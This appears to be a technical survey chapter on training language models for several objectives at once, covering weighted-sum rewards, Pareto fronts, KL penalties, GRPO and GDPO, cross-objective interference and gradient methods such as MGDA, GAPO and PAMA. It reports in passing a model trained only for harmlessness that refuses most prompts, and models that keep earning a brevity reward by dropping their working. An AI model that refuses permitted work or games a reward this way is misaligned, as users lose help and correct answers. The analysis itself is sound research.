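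Even when the front bulges slightly outward, most weights still select a policy at or near an extreme. Suppose harmlessness equals 1 − h^1.1, where h is helpfulness, and let w be the weight on helpfulness. If the developer tries weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, those from 0.1 to 0.4 give a helpfulness below 0.01, and those from 0.6 to 0.9 give exactly 1. Only w = 0.5 gives a compromise, with helpfulness of about 0.39 and harmlessness of about 0.65. To get a helpfulness between 0.1 and 0.9, the developer would have to choose a w between about 0.466 and 0.521.

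Das and Dennis (1997) explained in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* why evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced policies. Each weight corresponds to a slope of the front, so where the slope hardly changes, a narrow range of weights covers a long stretch of the front. This may matter for language models, since the results of Plaut's trained agents lay close to a straight line. However, those points came from separate training runs, and nobody knows how close they were to the true front.

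### Can weighted sums reach a dent in the front?

Das and Dennis also explained why weighted sums reach every part of a front only if it has no dents. Many papers on language models repeat this as a fixed limit of the method. For example, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights provably fail to capture non-convex fronts. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.)

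Small experiments seem to confirm that a weighted sum can land on an extreme policy. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained agents on a grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure is further away and each step loses the agent a point, so the agent trades treasure against time. The true front has ten solutions and curves inward throughout. Across 11 weightings, the weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the farthest. In a second grid world, with three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted sum found more solutions than Tchebycheff scoring did, so its performance depends heavily on the environment.

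But the claim leaves out policies that choose at random. For a given prompt, a policy's expected reward on objective i is

Σ π(y|x) · rᵢ(x, y)

summed over all responses y. This is linear in the probabilities π(y|x). If a developer uses one policy with probability p and another otherwise, the expected scores are p times the first policy's scores plus 1 − p times the second's. Mixing two policies therefore reaches every point on the line between them, and the attainable set is convex.

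Using B 45% of the time and D otherwise gives

- helpfulness: 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.68
- harmlessness: 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.69

C scores (0.68, 0.65), so the mixture dominates it. C was on the front only while the developer had to pick one of the five. The same applies to the submarine. One solution that the weighted sum missed collects 6.8 points of treasure with a time penalty of 7.5, where both figures count later rewards and steps for less. A submarine that went for the farthest treasure on a third of its trips and the nearest on the rest would average about the same treasure with a time penalty of 3.5.

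A language model can do this without a separate coin flip. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability can depend on everything written so far. With the right choice of these probabilities, a single model can in principle reproduce any mixture of two policies exactly.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the attainable sets of agents that act over many steps are convex, and that every Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of rewards for some choice of weights. They wrote that researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular in shape. Qiu and colleagues showed that with finitely many states and actions the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, so strictly positive weights are enough to reach the whole Pareto front.

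This settles whether suitable weights exist, but it doesn't give the developer much control. The mixture of B and D is best only at w = 0.467, where it ties with B, D and every other mixture of the two. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that nearly all weights lead to corners, and that a tiny error in the weight moves the maximum to a corner. A developer who trains with a weighted sum will therefore still get B or D. Lu, Herman and Yu add that even an algorithm given exactly the right weight would return an arbitrary point on that side.

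### Where the convexity argument stops

A network of limited size may be able to represent B and D but no good mixture of them, which would leave the dent in place. Lu, Wang and colleagues make the related argument that the mapping from a model's parameters to its scores is highly non-convex. This makes the maximum harder to find, but it doesn't prove that the front has a dent, since a non-convex mapping can still produce a convex set of scores. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that convergence guarantees which assume convexity don't apply directly to neural policies. A developer who wanted the mixture could still deploy both models and pick one at random for each request.

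Deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt, are another exception. Qiu and colleagues show that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal deterministic policies. The submarine agents learned to take the action with the highest score, which made their policies deterministic, so the theory explains why some solutions were missing.

Language models normally sample their responses, but training can remove much of the randomness. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually put all the probability on one answer if there is no KL penalty. The proof covers a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and small training steps.

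In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) saw a milder form of this in Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained models to write three answers at a time. When they scored every answer with the same fixed weights, the diversity of the answers stopped growing early in training. Their method instead draws random weights and rewards each set for its best answer under each draw, which encourages answers that make different tradeoffs. Even then, the best possible set never needs an unsupported answer such as C.

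The problem is less severe with a large set of prompts. Even a deterministic policy can respond like B to 45% of prompts and like D to the rest, which brings the average back to (0.68, 0.69). Rewards also differ between prompts, so the policy switches from one kind of response to the other at different weights for different prompts. As the weights change, the average over thousands of prompts may then shift gradually instead of jumping as it would with five fixed candidates.

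The most serious objection is that no user of the mixture receives its average scores. Suppose every response from B scores (0.90, 0.50) and every response from D scores (0.50, 0.85). Each user gets one of these, never the average of (0.68, 0.69). If an acceptable response needs at least 0.60 on both objectives, every response from C is acceptable and none from the mixture is. Someone who judges each response by its weaker score would give C 0.65 and the mixture 0.50. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) redefines Pareto optimality for the whole distribution of outcomes for this kind of reason, with self-driving cars as an example. C is a sensible choice for users who care about each response, but maximizing a weighted sum of average rewards can't select it.

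### What the KL penalty changes

Most RLHF training also subtracts the KL penalty, which makes the solution smoother. For one prompt, let R(y) be the weighted reward of response y and π₀ the starting policy. Training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The best policy has the form given earlier, with the weighted reward in place of a single one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

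where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

R(y) = β · log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z

Substituting this for R(y) in J cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the only maximum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains the same proof.

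If A to E are five possible responses to one prompt, equally likely at the start, and the two objectives have equal weights, the responses' weighted rewards are 0.50, 0.70, 0.665, 0.675 and 0.50.

| β | A | B | C | D | E | Average helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.62, 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.63, 0.61 |
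| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.69, 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.86, 0.53 |

At β = 0.1, both objectives are better than at the start, and C still has a probability of 0.26. At β = 0.01, the policy gives B nine times out of ten, and harmlessness has fallen below its starting value. The weights were equal throughout, so β affects the balance between the objectives as well as how much the policy changes. Rewards and β affect the policy only through their ratio, so scoring the same responses from 0 to 10 with β = 0.1 would give the last row.

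The penalty also makes the change between D and B gradual instead of sudden. When w rises from 0.45 to 0.50, average helpfulness goes from 0.50 to 0.90 with no penalty, from 0.59 to 0.86 with β = 0.01, and from 0.64 to 0.69 with β = 0.1. Similarly, Lu, Herman and Yu proved that the best scores change continuously with the weights under an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a pull toward the starting policy.

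This smoothness sacrifices some reward. At β = 0.1 the policy averages (0.69, 0.64), while a mixture of B and D could reach (0.69, 0.68). Lu, Herman and Yu found the same tradeoff in a simulated hopping robot. Stronger entropy bonuses made training faster and steadier, but the strongest one lowered final performance.

A large β can also keep a policy extreme if it started that way. Suppose the starting policy refuses almost everything, giving E 96% of the time and each of the others 1%. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the optimal policy still gives E 83% of the time and averages (0.12, 0.94). Lowering β to 0.01 brings B back to 90%. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) points out that no β can introduce a response that has zero probability under the starting policy.

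Two papers seem to disagree about whether the penalty prevents a policy from collapsing onto a few responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it does, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the starting policy could produce. This is true, but the protection is weak, since at β = 0.01 the probability of A is about two in a billion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β causes collapse when the network can't represent the optimal policy, because the highest-scoring policies it can represent tend to be very concentrated. Concentration is also a drawback if priorities change later. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that training on one fixed weighting makes a model less useful for other weightings.

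### Theorems and measurements

With positive weights, the exact maximum of a weighted sum is always on the Pareto front, and the weights limit the rate at which it trades one objective for another. It is proven that weighted sums can miss points on the front when policies are deterministic, and that they can reach the whole front when policies can be mixed freely. A claim that weighted sums "provably fail" is therefore wrong unless it specifies which policies are allowed.

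Whether real language models end up near the extremes is an empirical question, because it depends on the shape of their fronts and on how close training gets to the maximum. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Under GRPO, cutting the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 did not push the model to an extreme. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.837, and average length fell from 701 to 650 tokens.

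Their alternative, meant to reach regions that fixed weights can't, increases the reward whenever a new version of the model extends the front. Starting from the accuracy-focused weights, it raised average accuracy to 0.850 and clarity from 0.962 to 0.970, and cut the length to 619 tokens. A model that is better on all three objectives also has a higher weighted sum, so the fixed-weight run had probably not reached its own maximum, and the improvement is better evidence of incomplete training than of a dent in the front.

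## Why does training drift even when the weights look balanced?

Even when a weighted sum has a balanced maximum, training may not reach it. Training changes a policy in many small steps, each based on a limited sample of responses, and a step that raises the combined score can lower one of the objectives. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang use the term *interference* for this failure, in which some objectives improve during training while another falls. Its causes include the responses the policy currently writes and the way GRPO, a popular algorithm, turns several rewards into a single training signal.

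### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang analyze one idealized training step. Let p(y) be the current probability of response y to some prompt, and s(y) its combined score. The step moves to the policy that maximizes the average score minus 1/η times the KL divergence from p. This is the KL-penalized problem from before, with the current policy as the reference and η = 1/β, so the solution has the same form:

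p⁺(y) = p(y) · exp(η · s(y)) / Z

When η is small, exp(η · s(y)) is close to 1 + η · s(y), and Z is close to 1 + η · s̄, where s̄ is the average score under p. Dividing one by the other gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η · (s(y) − s̄)]

Responses that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. To see what happens to objective m, multiply by its reward rₘ(y) and sum over all responses:

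change in average rₘ ≈ η · Σ p(y) · rₘ(y) · (s(y) − s̄) = η · Cov(rₘ, s)

So to first order an objective improves only if its reward covaries positively with the combined score, among the responses that the policy currently gives and averaged over prompts. With a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

Cov(rₘ, s) = wₘ · Var(rₘ) + Σ wⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other objectives. The first term is never negative. An objective is in danger when its own reward hardly varies between responses, or when it covaries negatively with objectives that have large weights or large swings in reward.

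Lu and Jiang work through a case with two responses, and policies B and D from the running example can supply the numbers. Suppose a model answers a prompt either like B (0.90, 0.50) or like D (0.50, 0.85), each half the time. With equal weights B scores 0.700 and D scores 0.675. Each step adds η · (0.700 − 0.675) to the log-odds of B. With η = 10, one step raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.56, and average harmlessness drops from 0.675 to 0.653. The covariance here is

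p · (1 − p) · (0.85 − 0.50) · (0.675 − 0.700) = −0.0022

where p is the probability of B, so the law predicts a change of −0.022, which is what happens. After ten steps the model answers like B 92% of the time and harmlessness is down to 0.53. A difference of 0.025 in the combined score was enough.

The covariance depends on the current policy, so its sign can change during training. Steps whose sizes add up to η produce the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 1/η, so the earlier table for the five responses also traces the course of a run with equal weights. In that run, harmlessness first rises, then drops below where it started. At first both objectives covary positively with the score, because A and E have the lowest scores and each is terrible on one objective. The two objectives therefore look compatible early in the run. Once training has removed A and E, the best-scoring response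 left is also the least harmless, so harmlessness falls.

If the weights are far from equal, one objective gets worse from the first step. In this example, both objectives improve at the start only if the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.46 and 0.53.

### What GRPO throws away

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with each other. It turns the reward rⱼ of each response into an *advantage*:

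Aⱼ = (rⱼ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With several objectives, developers usually add up the rewards and then normalize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information.

Suppose the group has two responses, and each can earn one point for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap. A response that is good on both objectives therefore gets no more credit than one that is good on only one.

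GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. The table shows the second response's advantage in each case. The first response's advantage is the same number with the opposite sign.

| First response (helpful, harmless) | Second response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

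GDPO then rescales all advantages in the training batch together, which keeps these distinctions. When three responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one objective and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, which is true of each reward taken alone.

Normalizing each reward separately also removes the problem of scale, since GDPO would produce the same advantages if harmlessness were scored from 0 to 5. But a trivial difference can count as much as a large one. In a group of two, a harmlessness gap of 0.01 gives advantages of ±0.71, and so does a helpfulness gap of 0.90. GDPO therefore no longer maximizes the weighted sum of the original rewards. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether small gaps are mostly noise.

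Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, math and code, but not on helpfulness or safety. On tool use, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Only removing the division by the standard deviation, which also keeps some of the lost information, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

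In math, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. Before training, the smallest model (DeepSeek-R1-1.5B) solved 29.8% of the problems on AIME, a set of competition problems, but broke the length limit in 91.5% of responses. GRPO reduced that to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO reduced it further, to 6.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy (29.4%). For the two larger models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, GDPO scored about 2 to 3 points higher than GRPO on AIME, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on several other tests.

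Training still favored the easier objective under GDPO. With either algorithm, the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Changing the weights did little to prevent this. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong responses hardly changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

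### How common is interference?

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest test so far, comparing nine algorithms for combining objectives. Five work on the rewards: the plain weighted sum, dynamic reward weighting, PAMA, and the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods, which use limits and targets. Four work on the gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. The study covers nine open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets, though not every combination of these.

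They say that an objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise in its curve and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improves. The main experiments use MATH-500, a set of math problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity. They ran the nine algorithms and their own method, COVER, on three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was always the objective that fell, and the results were similar when they repeated the runs with GRPO.

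To check that joint training was to blame, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone:

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Brevity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

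Joint training ended at an accuracy of 0.36, compared with 0.54 for training on accuracy alone. Early on the two were close, at 0.47 and 0.51. Accuracy then fell from its peak by 0.14 in joint training and by 0.06 in accuracy-only training, so general instability explains less than half of the fall in joint training.

The three rewards average 0.77 for the jointly trained model and 0.68 for the one trained on accuracy, so the joint model is better by the equal-weighted sum. The result therefore doesn't show that training failed to maximize its score. A response earned the brevity point if it was shorter than the average of all earlier responses in the same run. That average kept falling, and the model could keep earning the point by leaving out more of its working. This is a bad result for anyone who mainly wants correct answers, but equal weights on these three rewards favor it.

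The other datasets show similar effects where length matters. On the coding dataset MBPP, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.57 to 0.42. On XSum, a summarization dataset, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Their faithfulness score rose because it measures how much of the summary's wording also appears in the reference, and a summary that short can easily score well. Grade-school math problems showed no interference.

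One of the six datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, is about safety, and it showed no interference either. This is weak evidence, because Lu and Jiang scored harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language, which would pass dangerous instructions if they were politely worded. The model scored 0.999 both before and after training. They measured helpfulness by word count, capped at 120 words. The study is therefore good evidence about accuracy, clarity and brevity, but it provides almost no evidence about whether joint training makes a model less safe.

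The covariance law explains only part of the results. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, the helpfulness reward (again a capped word count) covaried negatively with the combined score on 42% of training prompts. That reward ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19. But on MATH-500, accuracy still fell from its peak even though fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for any objective. Coverage on XSum also collapsed, even though there were few negative covariances.

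Lu and Jiang attribute the drift to the law being local, meaning that it describes one update at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because a run is a series of updates, and accuracy would not fall if each one raised it. The law also assumes that the step is tiny, that the covariance estimates are accurate, and that each response's probability can change independently of the others. Real training uses finite steps, a few samples per prompt, and one set of parameters for all prompts. At least one of these differences must contribute to the drift, unless accuracy changes differently on the test prompts than on the training prompts.

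### Why most Qwen3 runs escaped

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. Only the plain weighted sum caused interference, and PAMA failed to learn. Model size does not explain this, because Qwen3-8B-Base also improved throughout, with accuracy rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of math problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another. Accuracy fell on three other models of about the same size, from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral 8B.

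Lu and Jiang offer an explanation based on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Let V be the average combined score and V₀ its best possible value. The condition says that for some μ > 0,

½ · ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ · (V₀ − V)

When μ is large, the gradient is large wherever the score is well below its maximum, so training can't get stuck on a plateau. μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a good probability, when that response has a high combined score, and when the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce each other. A model with a small μ may stall at a point that favors the easy objectives.

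They did not measure these quantities, which would take far too much computation for a real model, and they present the result mainly as a way to explain what happens in training. The result also covers only the combined score, which can rise while the score for one objective falls.

Response length suggests a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B-Base shortened its answers from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while the four other large models went down to about 100. Answers also became very short, about 210 tokens, in the one Qwen3 run with interference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the two baselines that ended with the highest accuracy wrote answers three to four times as long as COVER's. Perhaps the Qwen3 models learned to write out their working concisely before the pressure for brevity removed it. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't explain why these models in particular managed it.

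### Changing the weights during training

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, follows directly from the covariance law. COVER keeps a running average of the covariance between each objective's reward and the training signal. When an objective's average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

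On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the results depended on the target for accuracy:

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The covariance was normally between 0.05 and 0.16. Targets within that range did not help, and at 0.20 or more the covariance never reached the target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. So where COVER helped, it was close to a fixed schedule that shifts weight to accuracy during training. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that it sacrifices brevity to protect accuracy rather than improving both.

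COVER also reduced the drop in pass rate on MBPP from 0.14 to 0.09, again with longer programs. It didn't preserve coverage on XSum, which fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weights had moved much. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 worked reliably, raising final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, so a developer would have to search for the right target for each model. COVER's best result was on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak, instead of 0.20, and ended at 0.65, the highest of any method.

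*Dynamic reward weighting*, from Lu, Wang and colleagues, comes in two versions. The first, for developers who already have weights in mind, is the method described earlier that increases the reward when the model extends the front. It multiplies all rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the increase in the area (or volume) that the front covers. A step that finds nothing new halves the rewards, and a large advance can nearly double them. The ratio between the objectives stays as the developer set it, so this version changes how hard training pushes and leaves the direction alone. In the standard form of GRPO it shouldn't even do that, since a factor common to all rewards cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The modest gains with GRPO on Qwen3-8B are therefore hard to credit to the method. With REINFORCE, an algorithm in which the factor can matter,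 average accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 when the weights favored accuracy, but with balanced weights it fell from 0.798 to 0.788.

The second version is for developers without fixed preferences. It compares the objectives' gradients and shifts weight toward those whose improvement contributes most to overall progress. In the original tests, it produced better Pareto fronts than fixed weights on Qwen3-8B, where the objectives tend to improve together anyway. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Lu and Jiang found that dynamic weighting reached an accuracy of 0.361, compared with 0.359 for the plain weighted sum. Yining Lu is the lead author of both papers, so careless testing by a rival does not explain the small gain.

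### Looking for a step that improves everything

Another family of methods drops fixed weights and searches at each step for a direction that raises every objective. An objective's gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the objective rises fastest. A small step d changes objective i by approximately the inner product of d with the objective's gradient gᵢ, so the step raises every objective if all these products are positive.

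The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds such a step by mixing the gradients and choosing the shortest possible mixture:

minimize ‖c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … ‖, where the cᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1

If the shortest mixture of the objectives' gradients isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, no direction improves all of them at once, and the algorithm stops.

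For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, with gradients (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. An equal-weighted sum moves along their average, (1, 0.5). The inner products are 3 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, so harmlessness falls. For two opposed gradients the shortest mixture has

c₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖² = (2 + 3) / 17 = 0.29

and c₂ = 0.71, which gives the direction (0.18, 0.71). Now both inner products are 0.53. Both objectives improve, and at the same rate, but helpfulness rises far more slowly than it would have under the weighted sum.

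This equal rate becomes a problem once one objective is nearly finished. Suppose the harmlessness gradient shrinks to (−0.1, 0.1). The shortest mixture then consists almost entirely of this small gradient, and both inner products fall to 0.009. Progress on helpfulness has almost stopped, although its own gradient is as large as before. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, propose a fix called GAPO, which divides each gradient by its length before looking for the shortest mixture. (A variant divides by the squared length.) They trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness:

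| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |

The two single-objective models are extreme in the same sense as A and E. The one trained only for harmlessness refuses most prompts. GAPO's model scores higher than MGDA's on both objectives and is much better balanced than either single-objective model. Training and scoring used the same reward models, but GPT-4o also preferred GAPO's answers to the starting model's on separate prompts for each objective.

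It is less clear how much of this comes from searching for a joint improvement. When two gradients have equal length, their shortest mixture is always halfway between them. GAPO with two objectives therefore just averages the normalized gradients with equal weights, and needs no search. Its advantage over MGDA comes from putting the gradients on a common scale, much as GDPO does with rewards. Li and colleagues also compared unequal weights on normalized gradients with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards. The normalized version was mostly better at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. To save memory, they used only the gradients of the model's last layer, so the guarantee of joint improvement doesn't extend to the rest of the network.

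MGDA did less well in Lu and Jiang's math experiments, where its accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base fell 0.42 from its peak, the worst result of any method on that model. On IFEval it reached a perfect helpfulness score, but instruction following ended at 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the weighted sum. Lu and Jiang also found that the objectives' gradients rarely pointed against each other and became nearly perpendicular as training went on, so a method designed to resolve opposing gradients had few conflicts to resolve.

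### PAMA's two records

Computing a separate gradient for each objective takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, which avoids this by using advantages instead of gradients. Each response has one advantage per objective, so the shortest mixture is easy to compute. The mixture is zero if some advantages are positive and others negative, and it equals the smallest advantage if all are positive. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero to make training more stable. He and Maghsudi prove that, under smoothness assumptions, PAMA converges to a point where no joint improvement remains.

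The PAMA paper compares PAMA with a weighted sum and an approximate form of MGDA in three experiments, which train GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) to write long, funny answers, and LLaMA-2 7B to write long, harmless ones. PAMA beat both alternatives each time. On LLaMA-2, harmlessness rose steadily under PAMA, leveled off lower under the weighted sum, and swung up and down under MGDA.

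PAMA did not repeat this kind of success on other tasks in two later papers. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Accuracy was 0.34 to 0.38 with PAMA and 0.78 to 0.84 with fixed weights, while responses averaged about 1,930 tokens with PAMA and 565 to 872 with fixed weights. In Lu and Jiang's runs, Qwen3-8B-Base started at an accuracy of 0.31 and about 1,900 tokens, so PAMA seems to have left the model nearly unchanged. Lu and Jiang also report that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base both failed to learn the math task with PAMA. On IFEval, training with PAMA drifted to responses of maximum length.

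These are two reimplementations by overlapping teams, so both may share a mistake. The first team worked from the paper's description because the code was not public. The formula also suggests why the method might fail on these tasks. If PAMA applies it to each response, the model learns from a response only if that response is better than expected on every objective. Long answers that are also positive or harmless should be common, but answers that are unusually accurate, clear and short at once may be too rare for the model to start improving.

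### Stopping at an unbalanced point

Even when these methods work as designed, they stop wherever the shortest mixture of gradients is zero. Such a point is called *Pareto stationary*. A one-parameter model shows how little this has to do with balance. Let

- helpfulness = 1 − t²
- harmlessness = 1 − (1 − t)²

Between t = 0 and t = 1, raising t increases harmlessness and lowers helpfulness. The two gradients have opposite signs, so some weighted average of them is zero and MGDA doesn't move. If training starts below t = 0, MGDA raises both objectives until t reaches 0 and then stops, with scores of (1, 0), the same as policy A's. If training starts above t = 1, MGDA stops at t = 1, with scores of (0, 1), the same as policy E's. GAPO stops at the same two points.

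The stopping point at t = 0 is as extreme as a tradeoff can be. A tiny increase in t would lower helpfulness slightly and raise harmlessness far more, and the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the step gets smaller, as in Geoffrion's example. A method that accepts only joint improvements still stops there, because any such step lowers helpfulness. In this case, an equal-weighted sum leads to the balanced policy at t = 0.5, where both scores are 0.75.

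A stationary point is not always on the Pareto front. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) construct two losses that a single point can minimize together. MGDA reaches a valley where the second loss is at its minimum. The gradient of that loss is zero there, so the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is also zero, and MGDA stalls, although moving along the valley would reduce the first loss without raising the second.

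Their own method divides each gradient by the objective's remaining loss to calculate the mixture weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. Objectives with more left to gain get more weight. On the toy problem, this reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for normalized gradients and 1,201 for equal weights. In the one-parameter model, it would also continue to t = 0.5 if each objective's loss is the gap between its score and 1. It can do so because it no longer guarantees that every objective improves. For example, with the earlier gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1) and remaining losses of 3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, it would take a step that lowers harmlessness.

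The new method's benefit was small on real models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback, with DPO losses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Net win rates (wins minus losses) against reference answers rose by 2.3 and 4.7 points over the starting models. For Gemma, equal weights scored within a point of the new method on each objective. The researchers did not include a harmlessness objective, and they expect larger gains where objectives conflict more strongly.

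Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that MGDA may settle at an arbitrary stationary point that doesn't reflect what the user wanted. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted sum of the DPO gradients and adds a correction toward the objective that would gain least. The correction is always shorter than the weighted gradient. Without a further limit, the correction tended to overshoot, so that an objective with a weight of 0.2 could dominate it. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave that objective.

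Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is also a stationary point of the weighted loss. RACO's result therefore depends on the chosen weights, unlike MGDA's. In the one-parameter model, equal weights would take RACO to t = 0.5. The difficulties with choosing weights and scales therefore also apply to RACO. But a neural network's loss has many stationary points, and RACO can reach a better one by taking a better route.

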